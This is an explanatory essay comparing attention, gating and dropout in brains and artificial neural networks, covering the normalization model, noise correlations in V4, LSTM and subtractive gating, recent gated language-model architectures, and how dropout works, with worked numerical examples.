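Attention usually raises firing rates by 20 to 30 per cent, with stronger effects in later visual areas, according to *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020). The increase also depends on the stimulus. In recordings by Williford and Maunsell from V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, attention raised firing by about 80 per cent for faint stimuli and about 20 per cent for high-contrast ones (reviewed in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, Reynolds and Heeger, 2009).

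An animal can also attend to a feature, such as a colour or a direction of motion, wherever it appears. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue recorded from neurons in area MT, which respond to particular directions of motion, while monkeys attended to a moving stimulus on the opposite side of the visual field from the area each neuron responds to. A neuron fired more if the attended direction was the one it preferred and less if it was the opposite one. In the feature-similarity gain model, which generalises from such results, attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how well the neuron's preference matches the attended feature or place.

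Attention has its largest effects when two stimuli fall inside one neuron's receptive field. If the neuron responds strongly to one stimulus and weakly to the other, its response to the pair rises when the animal attends to the first and falls when it attends to the second. According to the biased competition model, which Desimone and Duncan proposed in 1995, this happens because stimuli compete to drive neural responses and attention biases the competition towards the attended one.

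Attention also changes the noise in neural signals. A neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same, and physiologists often measure this variation with the Fano factor, the variance of the count divided by its mean. *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity* reports an average Fano factor in V4 of 0.881 at low attentional intensity and 0.865 at high intensity, a statistically reliable but very small drop.

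Noise that neurons share affects their combined signal more than independent noise does. Averaging 100 neurons removes nearly all of the independent noise but leaves the shared noise. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is about 11 per cent of a single neuron's variance. Halving the correlation lowers this to about 6 per cent, while doubling the number of neurons instead barely changes it.

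Cohen and Maunsell (2009), in *Attention improves performance primarily by reducing interneuronal correlations*, recorded dozens of V4 neurons at once and attributed over 80 per cent of the improvement in the population's signal to lower correlations between neurons. *Attentional modulation of neuronal variability in circuit models of cortex* reports that attention also lowered correlations across 3,170 recorded units, while slightly raising the variance.

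Estimates like the 80 per cent figure depend on assumptions about how later areas read the signal. In *Optogenetically induced low-frequency correlations impair perception*, Nandy, Nassi and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether shared noise harms perception, using light to stimulate V4 neurons at low frequency. The stimulation raised the correlations between neurons and made the animal worse at fine visual discriminations. This is good evidence that shared noise does harm perception, but it does not confirm the size of attention's contribution.

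The reduction in noise is not a side effect of higher firing rates. In *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues (2015) analysed V4 recordings and modelled shared noise as fluctuations in gain, the factor that scales a neuron's responses. In their model, raising the average gain alone would increase the correlations between neurons' noise, so attention also steadies the gain. In *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013) separated the two effects chemically in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the reduction in noise required glutamate receptors that the increase in firing did not.

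One complication is that an animal's attention wanders between trials. Denfield, Ecker and colleagues (2018) argue in *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex* that this wandering produces some of the variability that neurons share.

Neurons that represent an attended stimulus often fire more in step, especially at gamma frequencies of roughly 30 to 70 cycles a second. Spikes that arrive together have more effect on the receiving cells. But attention reduced gamma power in the V1 recordings by Herrero and colleagues.

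Much of the control over these changes comes from the frontal cortex. *Top-Down Control of Visual Attention by the Prefrontal Cortex* (Paneri and Gregoriou, 2017) reviews experiments on the frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze. When Moore and Fallah stimulated this area in monkeys with currents too weak to move the eyes, the monkeys became better at detecting a change at the location the stimulated site represented. Temporarily shutting down parts of the area impaired visual search, even when the eyes did not have to move.

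Rossi and colleagues disconnected the brain hemispheres of two monkeys and removed the prefrontal cortex on one side. A coloured cue showed the animals which stimulus to judge. On the affected side, they did badly when the cue's colour changed often but normally when it stayed the same. The lesion seems to have damaged the ability to switch attention to a new goal more than the ability to select a stimulus.

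The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to almost all visual areas, is also involved in attention. Saalmann and colleagues recorded from monkeys that had seen a cue and were waiting for the stimulus. According to *Top-down control of cortical gamma-band communication via pulvinar induced phase shifts*, attention strengthened the coordination between the pulvinar and two cortical areas at 10 to 15 cycles a second. Zhou (2017), in *Visual Attention Mechanisms in the Pulvinar-Cortex Circuits*, found that deactivating the pulvinar weakened attention's effects in V4. Deactivation also weakened V4's ordinary responses to stimuli, so the pulvinar may support vision in general, not only attention.

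### The normalization model and softmax

Experiments on attention had produced results that seemed to conflict. In some, attention multiplied a neuron's responses by a constant, while in others it acted as if the stimulus had higher contrast, or made the neuron more selective. Reynolds and Heeger showed that a single model could produce all of these effects. It builds on divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Leaving out a threshold for firing, the model is:

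R = (A × E) / (S + σ)

R is the neuron's response. E is the stimulus drive, the response that the stimulus would produce without attention or suppression. A is the attention field, which is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that represent the attended place or feature. S is the suppressive drive, an average of A × E over a broad pool of neurons. The constant σ determines the contrast at which the neuron reaches half its maximum response.

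Suppose the pool consists of two neurons, each driven by its own stimulus. Both have a drive of 10, σ is 2, and the result is multiplied by 60 to give spikes per second. Without attention, S is 10 and each neuron fires at 60 × 10/12 = 50 spikes per second. Attending to the first stimulus with A = 1.5 raises the first neuron's drive to 15 and S to 12.5. The first neuron now fires at 60 × 15/14.5, or about 62 spikes per second, and the second at 60 × 10/14.5, or about 41. The second neuron's response falls by 17 per cent although its drive has not changed.

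The model also explains why attention sometimes increases responses to faint stimuli most. If a single small stimulus lies inside a broad attention field, attention multiplies the top of the fraction and the pool equally, so the response is proportional to A × E / (A × E + σ). With the same σ and A as before, attention raises the response to a faint stimulus with a drive of 1 by 29 per cent, and to a strong one with a drive of 10 by only 6 per cent. If the stimulus is large and the attention field narrow, much of the pool lies outside the attended area, and attention substantially increases responses to strong stimuli too.

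Reynolds and Heeger suggest that such differences in size explain why two studies of V4 disagreed about high-contrast stimuli. The stimuli did differ in size, but nobody had measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention. Reynolds and Heeger also adjusted the model's settings until its output resembled the results, instead of formally fitting the model to the data. Their account shows that the two studies' findings are compatible, but it did not predict them.

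Softmax is a form of divisive normalization in which the drive is the exponential of the item's score, every item belongs to the pool and σ is 0. Adding about 0.41 to a score multiplies its exponential by 1.5, just as the attention field multiplied the drive. If there are two items with equal scores, raising one score by this amount changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4.

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, proposed a version that is even closer to machine attention. In their model, a neuron's response to two stimuli is a weighted average of its inputs from each. Without a further exponent that they include, the formula is:

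R = (N₁I₁ + N₂I₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

The inputs I₁ and I₂ correspond to the values in a transformer, and each N divided by the sum of the Ns corresponds to a softmax weight. If I₁ is 60, I₂ is 10 and the weights are equal, the response is 35. If attention then multiplies N₁ by 1.5, the response rises to 40, and if it multiplies N₂ by 1.5 instead, the response falls to 30. In Lee and Maunsell's simulation, moving attention between a preferred and a non-preferred stimulus in the same receptive field changed the response about six times as much as moving it towards or away from a single stimulus.

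Both calculations can also range from averaging the items to selecting one almost entirely. Softmax behaves like a winner-take-all rule when the scores are far apart. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites monkey recordings in which neurons often responded as if only one of several stimuli were present, and notes that normalization also predicts this.

The scores also have a biological parallel in feature-similarity gain, where the effect of attention on a neuron depends on how well the neuron's preference matches the attended feature. The dot product of a query and a key similarly measures how well they match. However, a neuron's preference is fairly stable, whereas a transformer computes new keys for every text.

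Softmax has no equivalent of the constant σ, so if it has only one item to weigh, that item gets a weight of 1 however badly it matches the query. Machine attention therefore cannot strengthen or ignore a lone item, while biological attention can make a large difference to a single faint stimulus.

The two calculations do overlap, but the part they share, normalization, is not specific to attention. Researchers introduced the normalization model in the early 1990s to explain how visual neurons suppress one another's responses, and later extended it to attention. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution may have adapted existing normalization circuits for selecting stimuli. The 2012 image networks of Hinton and colleagues also used a similar division, though researchers did not call it attention.

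### Control, capacity, timing and learning

In the monkey experiments, a cue can change which stimulus matters without changing the stimuli, and signals from the frontal cortex carry the new goal to the visual areas. The decoder in the 2014 translation network plays a roughly similar role, because its state is separate from the stored vectors and determines their weights. Self-attention lacks this separation, since the queries come from the same tokens as the keys and values. Lindsay therefore considers self-attention less similar to biological attention than the 2014 design, and considers priming, where one word affects how a person processes later ones, its closest psychological parallel.

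A written instruction can still steer a transformer, because its tokens affect the vectors from which later layers compute their queries. But the original transformer has no separate store for keeping a goal from one step to the next, so the instruction must stay in the input. The Transmitter describes this as externalising working memory. A monkey, by contrast, has to remember a cue after it disappears.

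The two kinds of attention also treat limited capacity differently. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head in a transformer's encoder computes a million weights. The original encoder had eight heads in each of six layers, so it would compute 48 million weights, and four times as many for a text twice as long. Lindsay still sees a limited resource, at least in translation, because the decoder receives an average instead of the whole source sentence. That describes the output fairly, but attention in a transformer saves no computation, just as it saved none in the 2014 network.

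Animals also deal with limited capacity by moving their eyes. People shift their gaze several times a second to point the fovea at what they need. Readers sometimes look back to find the noun a pronoun refers to. A transformer can give a large weight to the same noun, but it already has every token in full detail, so it doesn't need to choose what to sample next. The glimpse models for images do make that choice.

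Biological attention takes time. A sudden bright distractor attracts attention for about 80 to 130 milliseconds, and people tend not to return to places they have just looked at, which requires some memory of those places. A transformer computes all the attention weights in a layer together and has no internal activity that continues between steps. The Transmitter says that ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a separate program. Bahdanau's network is again closer to the brain because its decoder carries a state from word to word, though that state changes with each word and not with elapsed time.

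Biological attention changes the responses of the neurons that represent the stimulus, whereas machine attention leaves the stored values unchanged and changes only how much each contributes to a particular average. A thousand tokens can therefore each weight the same values differently at once. A V4 neuron has only one firing rate at a time, so when attention raises that rate, every cell the neuron connects to receives the stronger signal. Synchrony may partly overcome this limit, if the same spikes have more effect on the receiving cells that are in step with them.

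Machine attention has no counterpart to the reduction in noise. A trained transformer computes the same attention weights each time it receives the same text, apart from rounding, so it has no trial-to-trial variability to reduce. If Cohen and Maunsell's estimate is right, machine attention lacks most of what attention does for the signal in V4. The normalization model, which softmax resembles, also leaves out the reduction in noise, so it describes only part of biological attention. *An Extended Normalization Model of Attention Accounts for Feature-Based Attentional Enhancement* acknowledges that the model explains performance through average firing rates and does not consider correlations or variability.

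Learning is harder to compare. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English–German network on about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, using backpropagation to set the tables that produce the queries, keys and values. After training, those tables stay fixed while the attention weights change with every input. Animals also learn slowly but redirect their attention quickly, and a trained monkey can follow a new cue on each trial. Lindsay notes that researchers have studied other aspects of attention more than how animals learn to direct it. Brain imaging suggests that this learning mainly changes areas that control attention, not the sensory pathways. In a transformer, training changes both the tables that determine the attention weights and those that produce the values.

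### Can neurons multiply two activity vectors?

The Transmitter also objects that the transformer's calculation would be hard for neurons to perform. Most neural-network operations multiply a vector of activity by a table of learned weights, which can correspond to the strengths of synapses. In a dot product between a query and a key, however, both vectors are activity and change with every input, so neither can be stored in synapses that change slowly. The Transmitter calls the dot product "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons".

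The objection does not apply to every kind of scoring. Bahdanau and colleagues multiply the decoder's state and the stored vector by separate tables of learned weights, add the results and pass the sum through an S-shaped function. These are ordinary operations for an artificial network, and none of them multiplies one activity vector by another. This older design only reduces the difficulty, though, because the weighted average that follows still multiplies each stored vector by a weight that the network has just computed from activity.

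Vaswani and colleagues preferred dot products to additive scoring for their speed, not for any similarity to neurons. In theory the two methods need a similar amount of computation, but dot products run much faster in practice because computers have highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

Physiology also gives some reason to doubt the general form of the objection. Attention often multiplies a neuron's response by a roughly constant factor, so the brain can evidently produce the effect of multiplying one changing signal by another. The normalization model represents this as the product A × E, but Reynolds and Heeger deliberately left open which cells and synapses carry it out. The measured effect is also much simpler than a dot product. A typical increase of 20 to 30 per cent amounts to multiplying a response by 1.2 or 1.3, whereas a single score in the original transformer requires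 summing 64 products, and the network needs a score for every pair of tokens.

The objection is therefore a persuasive argument that neurons don't carry out the transformer's formula as written, comparing all pairs of tokens at once, but a much weaker argument that neurons cannot let one signal scale another. Some researchers have proposed circuits that might compute transformer attention by other means. These proposals have to explain both how the brain would hold many keys and values at the same time and how it would multiply them.

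A complete list of differences would not show which ones affect performance. A network without noise has no obvious use for a mechanism that reduces noise, whereas a lasting goal or a limit on processing might help with some tasks and hinder others. The effects of even much smaller changes are hard to predict from the formulas. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, replaced their fixed sine and cosine patterns with position markers that the network learned. They had to train both versions to discover that the results were nearly identical.

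## Gating: the calculation compared with measured circuits

A gate multiplies a signal by one number, so it is much simpler than machine attention. An LSTM recomputes its gates at every step from the current input and its own last output, and uses them to protect a stored value. Circuits in the brain are known to block signals or let them through, but there is much weaker evidence that they compute gates in this way or use them to protect stored values.

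### Why errors fade

A plain recurrent network updates its state h at each time step t with one formula:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here x is the input, W and R are tables of learned weights, and b is a bias. Whatever the network remembers must pass through R and tanh again at every step. Hochreiter's analysis showed that the error signal travels back through the same steps. In a single unit that feeds back to itself, each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of tanh, which is at most 1.

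A long product of factors rarely stays near 1. If each factor is 1.1, the error signal grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and training becomes unstable. Factors below 1 do less obvious damage. The network still learns, but mainly from recent steps, because backpropagation corrects each weight by adding up contributions from all the earlier steps, and the older contributions shrink. If each factor is one half and the steps otherwise matter equally, the three latest steps supply seven-eighths of the total.

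The Transmitter notes that transformers avoid this problem because they label each token with its position instead of carrying the past forward from state to state. The error then has to cross the network's layers, which are far fewer than the words in a long text.

### The LSTM cell

An LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state c, which it changes mostly by addition. Costa, Shillingford and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks*, give the version that became standard:

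- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + R₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + R₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + R₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- New content: zₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + R₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × zₜ
- Output: hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The S-shaped function σ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and each memory cell has its own three gates. Suppose a cell holds 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the new content is 0.5. The cell then holds 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the output gate is 0.5, the rest of the network receives 0.5 × tanh(1.9), or about 0.48.

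Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added one around 2000, because without it the cell's state can keep growing when the input is continuous.

If nothing new comes in, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of a stored value after ten steps, while a gate of 1 keeps it all. The error signal travelling back along the cell state passes through the same gates, so it shrinks by the same proportion. The forget gate brings back the fading that the 1997 cell was built to prevent, but the network can now learn when to allow it. The gate's starting value therefore matters too. A bias of 0 gives gates near 0.5 before training, and about 0.1 per cent of the error signal survives ten steps back. Costa and colleagues started with a bias of 1, which gives gates near 0.73 and preserves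 about 4 per cent.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Bahdanau's translation network used, has no separate cell state and needs only two gates. An update gate u mixes the old state with new content:

hₜ = (1 − u) × hₜ₋₁ + u × new content

A reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing the new content. When the update gate u is 0.1, a GRU keeps nine-tenths of its old state and adds one-tenth of the new content. An LSTM can keep all of its old state and add new content in the same step, which a GRU cannot do.

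### Gates in recent language models

The original transformer had no gates of this kind. They returned largely because transformers are expensive to run on long texts, where the stored keys and values grow with every token. State-space models carry a state of fixed size instead. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of an earlier model, Mamba-2, as:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

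The number α lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. The formula α = e^(ΔA) comes from equations for continuous change over time, where A is negative and the model computes the step size Δ from the current token. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 gives an α of 0.90, and a Δ of 1 gives 0.37. A large Δ also gives the current token more weight. Unlike an LSTM's gates, α does not depend on the previous state, so a computer can compute its values for a whole text at once.

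Multiplying a stored value by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never reverse its sign. This makes it harder to track parity, meaning whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, because the answer has to flip each time a 1 appears. Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on the arithmetic tasks that Lahoti and colleagues tried. Their own model, which uses complex numbers so that the state can rotate as well as shrink, solved them almost perfectly.

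Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, stores associations between keys and values in a table. In the update described in *SWGDN* (2026), the network shrinks the whole table by a factor α, looks up the stored value for the current key, and adds a fraction β of the difference between the new value and the stored one. If the stored value is 0.8 after shrinking, the new value is 2 and β is 0.5, the stored value becomes 1.4. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single α with a separate one for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some features while it forgets others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that one number, β, still sets both how much old content to erase and how much new content to write. The update gate of a GRU also controls both together.

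Very large models now use these gates. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released that November, keeps all 69, and the other 24 layers in both models use gated forms of attention. Kimi (2026) justifies the design on engineering grounds, as a way to improve the flow of information across long sequences and many layers.

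Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of adding gates to ordinary attention. They multiplied the output of each attention head by gates computed from the current token. Their main tests used models with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gates added 201 million parameters. Adding 400 million parameters elsewhere instead lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

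The gate also makes up for a limitation of softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. In the model without gates, an average of 46.7 per cent of attention went to the first token of the text, whatever it was. With gates, the figure was 4.8 per cent, because a gate near 0 can suppress the head's output.

Qiu and colleagues concluded that gates should multiply the signal rather than add to it, but the advantage of multiplication is less certain than their main comparison suggests. The adding gate had a worse perplexity, 5.82, but it also used a different activation function. A multiplying gate with that same function also scored 5.82, although it did better than the adding gate on three of the four other tests. This uncertainty matters here because many of the brain's gates may not multiply.

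### Candidate gates in the brain

Inhibitory neurons are the most obvious candidates for the gate. Costa and colleagues describe basket cells, which contact the cell bodies of nearby excitatory neurons and can supply inhibition that closely matches the excitation arriving there. The two cancel, so the receiving neuron ignores the input by default. The gate opens when something quiets the basket cells, an effect called disinhibition. The cortex can produce this effect because it has inhibitory cells that mainly target other inhibitory cells.

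Other inhibitory neurons contact dendrites. Inhibition on one branch can weaken its inputs while inputs on other branches still reach the cell body, so a single neuron could in principle have several gates. These gates could control particular sources of information only if inputs from different sources arrived on different branches and the inhibition targeted individual branches. An artificial unit has no branches and needs a separate gate for each pathway.

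The third candidate is a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to the thalamus and back. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire continuously and inhibit the thalamus. When certain neurons in the striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, become active, they inhibit those output neurons. That frees the thalamus to excite the prefrontal cortex, which can then take in new information.

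Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a model of working memory on this loop in *Making working memory work* (2006). The model's prefrontal cortex consists of separate groups of neurons, called stripes, and the basal ganglia can open the gate to one stripe while the others keep their contents. This is useful in one of their tasks, where a person watches a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and after a 2 it is a B followed by a Y. The person has to remember the digit while replacing the letters. With a single gate for all of memory, the model would either lose the digit or shut out the letters.

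O'Reilly and Frank also wanted to explain what controls the gate without assuming a little person inside the head who already knows what is worth remembering. In their model, reward-related dopamine signals train the striatum, so it learns to store the items that turn out to be useful. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a later model of the same circuit, in which reinforcement learning also adjusts how the circuit allocates its storage. In simulations, this increased effective memory capacity and reduced errors.

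*Dopamine modulation in the basal ganglia locks the gate to working memory* (Gruber, Dayan and colleagues, 2006) gives a different account of the same anatomy, in which the basal ganglia protect memories already in the cortex. Their output releases selected cortical activity from inhibition, which strengthens it against noise and distraction. In LSTM terms, O'Reilly and Frank's loop works mainly as an input gate, while Gruber's is closer to a forget gate held near 1. Dopamine trains the gate in O'Reilly and Frank's model, but in Gruber's it holds the gate in place by stabilising the striatum. Evidence that the basal ganglia disinhibit the thalamus would not show which model is right, because both need that step.

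Modellers of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia have named the LSTM as one of their inspirations, so the resemblance between their models and the LSTM is not a clear case of convergence. It may be partly borrowed from engineering.

### Gates that subtract

In the most detailed comparison between the LSTM and a cortical circuit, Costa and colleagues assigned each part of the LSTM to a cell type. Excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the cortex supply the new content, a network of mutually connected neurons in layer 5 holds the memory, and basket cells act as the input and output gates. Layer-5 neurons do have many connections with one another, and their activity can outlast a stimulus.

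The match breaks down at the multiplication signs. To a first approximation, Costa and colleagues argue, excitatory and inhibitory currents add and subtract. They therefore built a network, the subLSTM, with these updates:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − iₜ

hₜ = σ(cₜ) − oₜ

Closing a subtracting gate takes more information than closing a multiplying one, because the inhibition has to match the input, whereas a multiplying gate at 0 blocks an input of any size. If the new content is 0.7, an inhibition of 0.7 cancels it, but 0.5 lets 0.2 through and 0.9 lowers the stored value by 0.2. Small mismatches also add up. With a forget gate of 1, an error of 0.01 in the same direction at every step shifts the stored value by 1 after 100 steps. The close balance of excitation and inhibition in cortex is therefore important to the proposal.

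Subtractive gating has an advantage in training. In an LSTM, the correction to the weights that produce new content is multiplied by the values of the input and output gates, so if both are 0.1, the correction shrinks to a hundredth of its size. A subLSTM doesn't have these factors, so a closed gate does not block the correction. The drawback, which Costa and colleagues do not dwell on, is that the weights are also corrected when the gate has cancelled their contribution. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced gates partly to protect weights from conflicting corrections.

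Costa and colleagues tested two versions. One kept the LSTM's multiplying forget gate. The other replaced it with a constant rate of decay that each unit learned in training, which they considered more plausible biologically. In the first task, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, 784 steps per image, and the subtracting networks with 100 units did about as well as an LSTM. The second task was predicting the next word on two standard collections, Penn Treebank, with 929,000 training words, and WikiText-2, with about 2 million. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better:

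| Units per layer | Treebank: LSTM | Treebank: subLSTM | Treebank: fixed decay | WikiText-2: LSTM | WikiText-2: subLSTM | WikiText-2: fixed decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 215.9 | 222.8 | 213.9 | 271.4 | 268.3 | 259.9 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 102.8 | 103.4 | 105.1 |
| 200 | 74.6 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 94.3 |
| 650 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 79.5 |

The fixed-decay networks had slightly more units than the first column shows (750 in the last row), to make up for having fewer forget-gate parameters.

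Costa and colleagues call these results similar, which is fair for small networks but overstates the match for large ones. The LSTM had lower perplexity at every size from 100 units up. On Penn Treebank, the subLSTM's perplexity was 3 per cent higher than the LSTM's at 100 units, 7 per cent higher at 200 and 18 per cent higher at 650. The gap on WikiText-2 was smaller but also widened with size. Today's networks are much larger, so the trend suggests that subtractive gating may be a poor engineering choice, although four sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

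The tables also don't include a network without input and output gates, so it is unclear how much of the performance came from subtractive gating and how much from a memory cell with a slow decay. The fixed-decay subLSTM, which has no multiplying gate, beat the other subLSTM by more than 5 points on the largest Penn Treebank test, which suggests that much of the performance came from the decay.

### What the LSTM leaves out

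An LSTM has three gates for every memory cell, each with its own weights from every input. In the cortex, only about one in five neurons is inhibitory, and a single basket cell contacts many neighbours, so cortical gates are likely to be shared and coarse. Sharing gates may hurt performance less than expected. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the separate gates on the 128 entries of each attention head's output with a single gate per head, perplexity rose only from 5.76 to 5.79, while the added parameters fell from 201 million to 1.6 million.

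The gates in an LSTM also do not reflect differences between cell types. Basket cells and dendrite-targeting cells act on different parts of a neuron, and LSTM units do not follow Dale's principle, the division into excitatory and inhibitory cells. The subLSTM has both limitations, which Costa and colleagues left for future work. Other researchers have since trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. The subLSTM's output can even be negative, unlike a firing rate.

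The LSTM calculation also leaves out timing. A computer calculates an LSTM's gates and its new content within the same step, so the gates are always ready for the content. In the brain, inhibition that a signal triggers through an intermediate cell arrives later than the signal itself, and the route through the striatum and thalamus has several more synapses, which add further delay. A brief input could pass through before the gate closes, or end before it opens, unless the brain sets the gate in advance or keeps the input active longer.

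The gates also learn differently. Backpropagation gives every gate in an LSTM its own error signal, traced back through time to the moment when the gate should have acted differently. The gates in O'Reilly and Frank's model have to learn from reward, which depends on whether a trial went well or badly but doesn't identify the item the network should have stored. If Gruber and colleagues are right, dopamine also changes how firmly the gate holds while the animal is doing the task. An LSTM has no equivalent, because its weights stay fixed after training and it receives no outside signal for how much a memory matters.

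Hassabis and colleagues add that an LSTM mixes control and storage, whereas classic theories of human working memory describe an executive that directs separate stores. They cite this separation of control from storage as the inspiration for the differentiable neural computer, a network that learns to read from and write to an external memory. It solved problems that LSTMs failed to solve, such as finding the shortest route through a map of an underground railway.

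Finally, an LSTM depends on precise multiplication. This is easy for digital computers, but The Transmitter cites LSTM gating as an example of something much harder for biological circuits. A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 37 per cent of a value after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.01 would make the value grow to 2.7 times its original size. Neurons that hold a graded value by exciting one another need similar precision, because their feedback must replace almost exactly what leaks away, through synapses that often fail to release transmitter. Averaging over many synapses helps but requires more cells. A circuit can also avoid the problem by settling into one of two stable levels of activity, which small errors do not disturb, but it can then store only one of two values.

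### Blocking a signal and computing a gate

If silencing basket cells in a mouse makes the neurons they contact respond more strongly to a touch, then inhibition was holding the response back. Separate measurements are needed to show that the circuit stores anything, that the inhibition depends on what is stored, and that the animal learned to use that inhibition to protect a memory. Costa and colleagues draw on separate studies for persistent activity, balanced inhibition and the wiring of the cortical layers, and they offer the combined circuit as a hypothesis.

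Evidence that a whole system gates information is an even weaker guide to its mechanism. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer on a working-memory task. It had two layers, each with two attention heads, and no built-in gates. Each item in the task consisted of a symbol, the name of one of two registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The network had to judge whether the symbol matched the one currently in that register. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on new sequences, while the best shortcut they tested would score 80 per cent.

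The network's keys had come to function as an input gate. Items marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the second layer's attention, and items marked "ignore" 0.4 per cent. When Traylor and colleagues changed only the keys of a stored item, as if its instruction had been "ignore", attention moved away from it every time. The queries worked like an output gate by selecting which register to read.

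This is careful causal evidence, and it suggests that gating is a function very different systems can perform. The task cannot be solved reliably without selective storage, so any network that masters it must do something that fits the description. But the mechanisms can differ. An LSTM that closes its input gate loses the item permanently, while the transformer still has the ignored item in its input and gives it almost no weight. An experimenter who could observe only the answers could not tell the two apart, and a brain that passed the test might be using either mechanism or neither.

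Recordings can separate multiplying from subtracting more directly if the gate is held at one setting while the strength of the input varies. If the ungated responses are 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second, a gate that multiplies by one half gives 5, 10 and 15, and one that subtracts 5 gives 5, 15 and 25. Attention in the visual cortex often multiplies responses. The results for inhibition are mixed. Some inhibitory synapses open channels that let excitatory current leak out, which divides the change in voltage. Costa and colleagues cite work by Holt and Koch showing that the effect on firing rate is nevertheless subtractive, but they also cite studies in which inhibition both subtracts and divides. The operation that a cortical gate performs may therefore depend on the type of cell and on what else the circuit is doing.

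## Dropout: the algorithm compared with unreliable synapses and irregular spikes

Dropout silences randomly chosen units while a network trains. Writers have compared it to two kinds of randomness in the brain: synapses that fail to release transmitter and neurons that fire at irregular times. Neither closely matches dropout in its details. Hinton has nevertheless argued that irregular firing, like dropout, stops a system with a huge number of connections from overfitting when it has too few examples.

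### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training set instead of patterns that also hold for new examples. Backpropagation lowers the training error either way, so engineers hold out some data and watch for when the error on it starts to rise.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, fell to 4.015 by the 16th pass and then rose over the remaining 84.

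Dropout is a regularizer, a technique that limits overfitting. The most common regularizer is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

### How dropout works

For each training example, Srivastava and colleagues multiply the output y of every unit by its own random number r:

thinned output = r × y

The number r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The usual value of p is 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. Suppose three hidden units have outputs of 2, 1 and 4 and feed an output unit through weights of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.1. If r is 1 for all three, the output unit receives 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1. If r is 0 for the second unit only, that unit is removed and the output unit receives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

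Backpropagation then runs through the thinned network only. If the target is 1 and the output unit passes on its total unchanged, the shortfall is 0.6. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises by 0.01 × 0.6 × 2 to 0.412, and the third rises by 0.01 × 0.6 × 4 to −0.076. The second weight stays at 0.6 because no signal came through it. The two remaining units now produce 0.52, which is closer to the target, without any input from the dropped unit. A new random draw then decides which units to drop for the next example.

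After training, the network keeps every unit and multiplies the outgoing weights by p. With the original weights and p = 0.5, the output unit would receive 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The three units can be present or absent in eight combinations, which give totals of 0, 0.8, 0.6, −0.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 1, and these also average 0.5. The scaled network therefore computes the average of all eight thinned networks in one pass. This is exact only for a simple sum, and is an approximation with curved activation functions and more layers. An equivalent version divides the surviving outputs by p during training, so the finished network needs no scaling.

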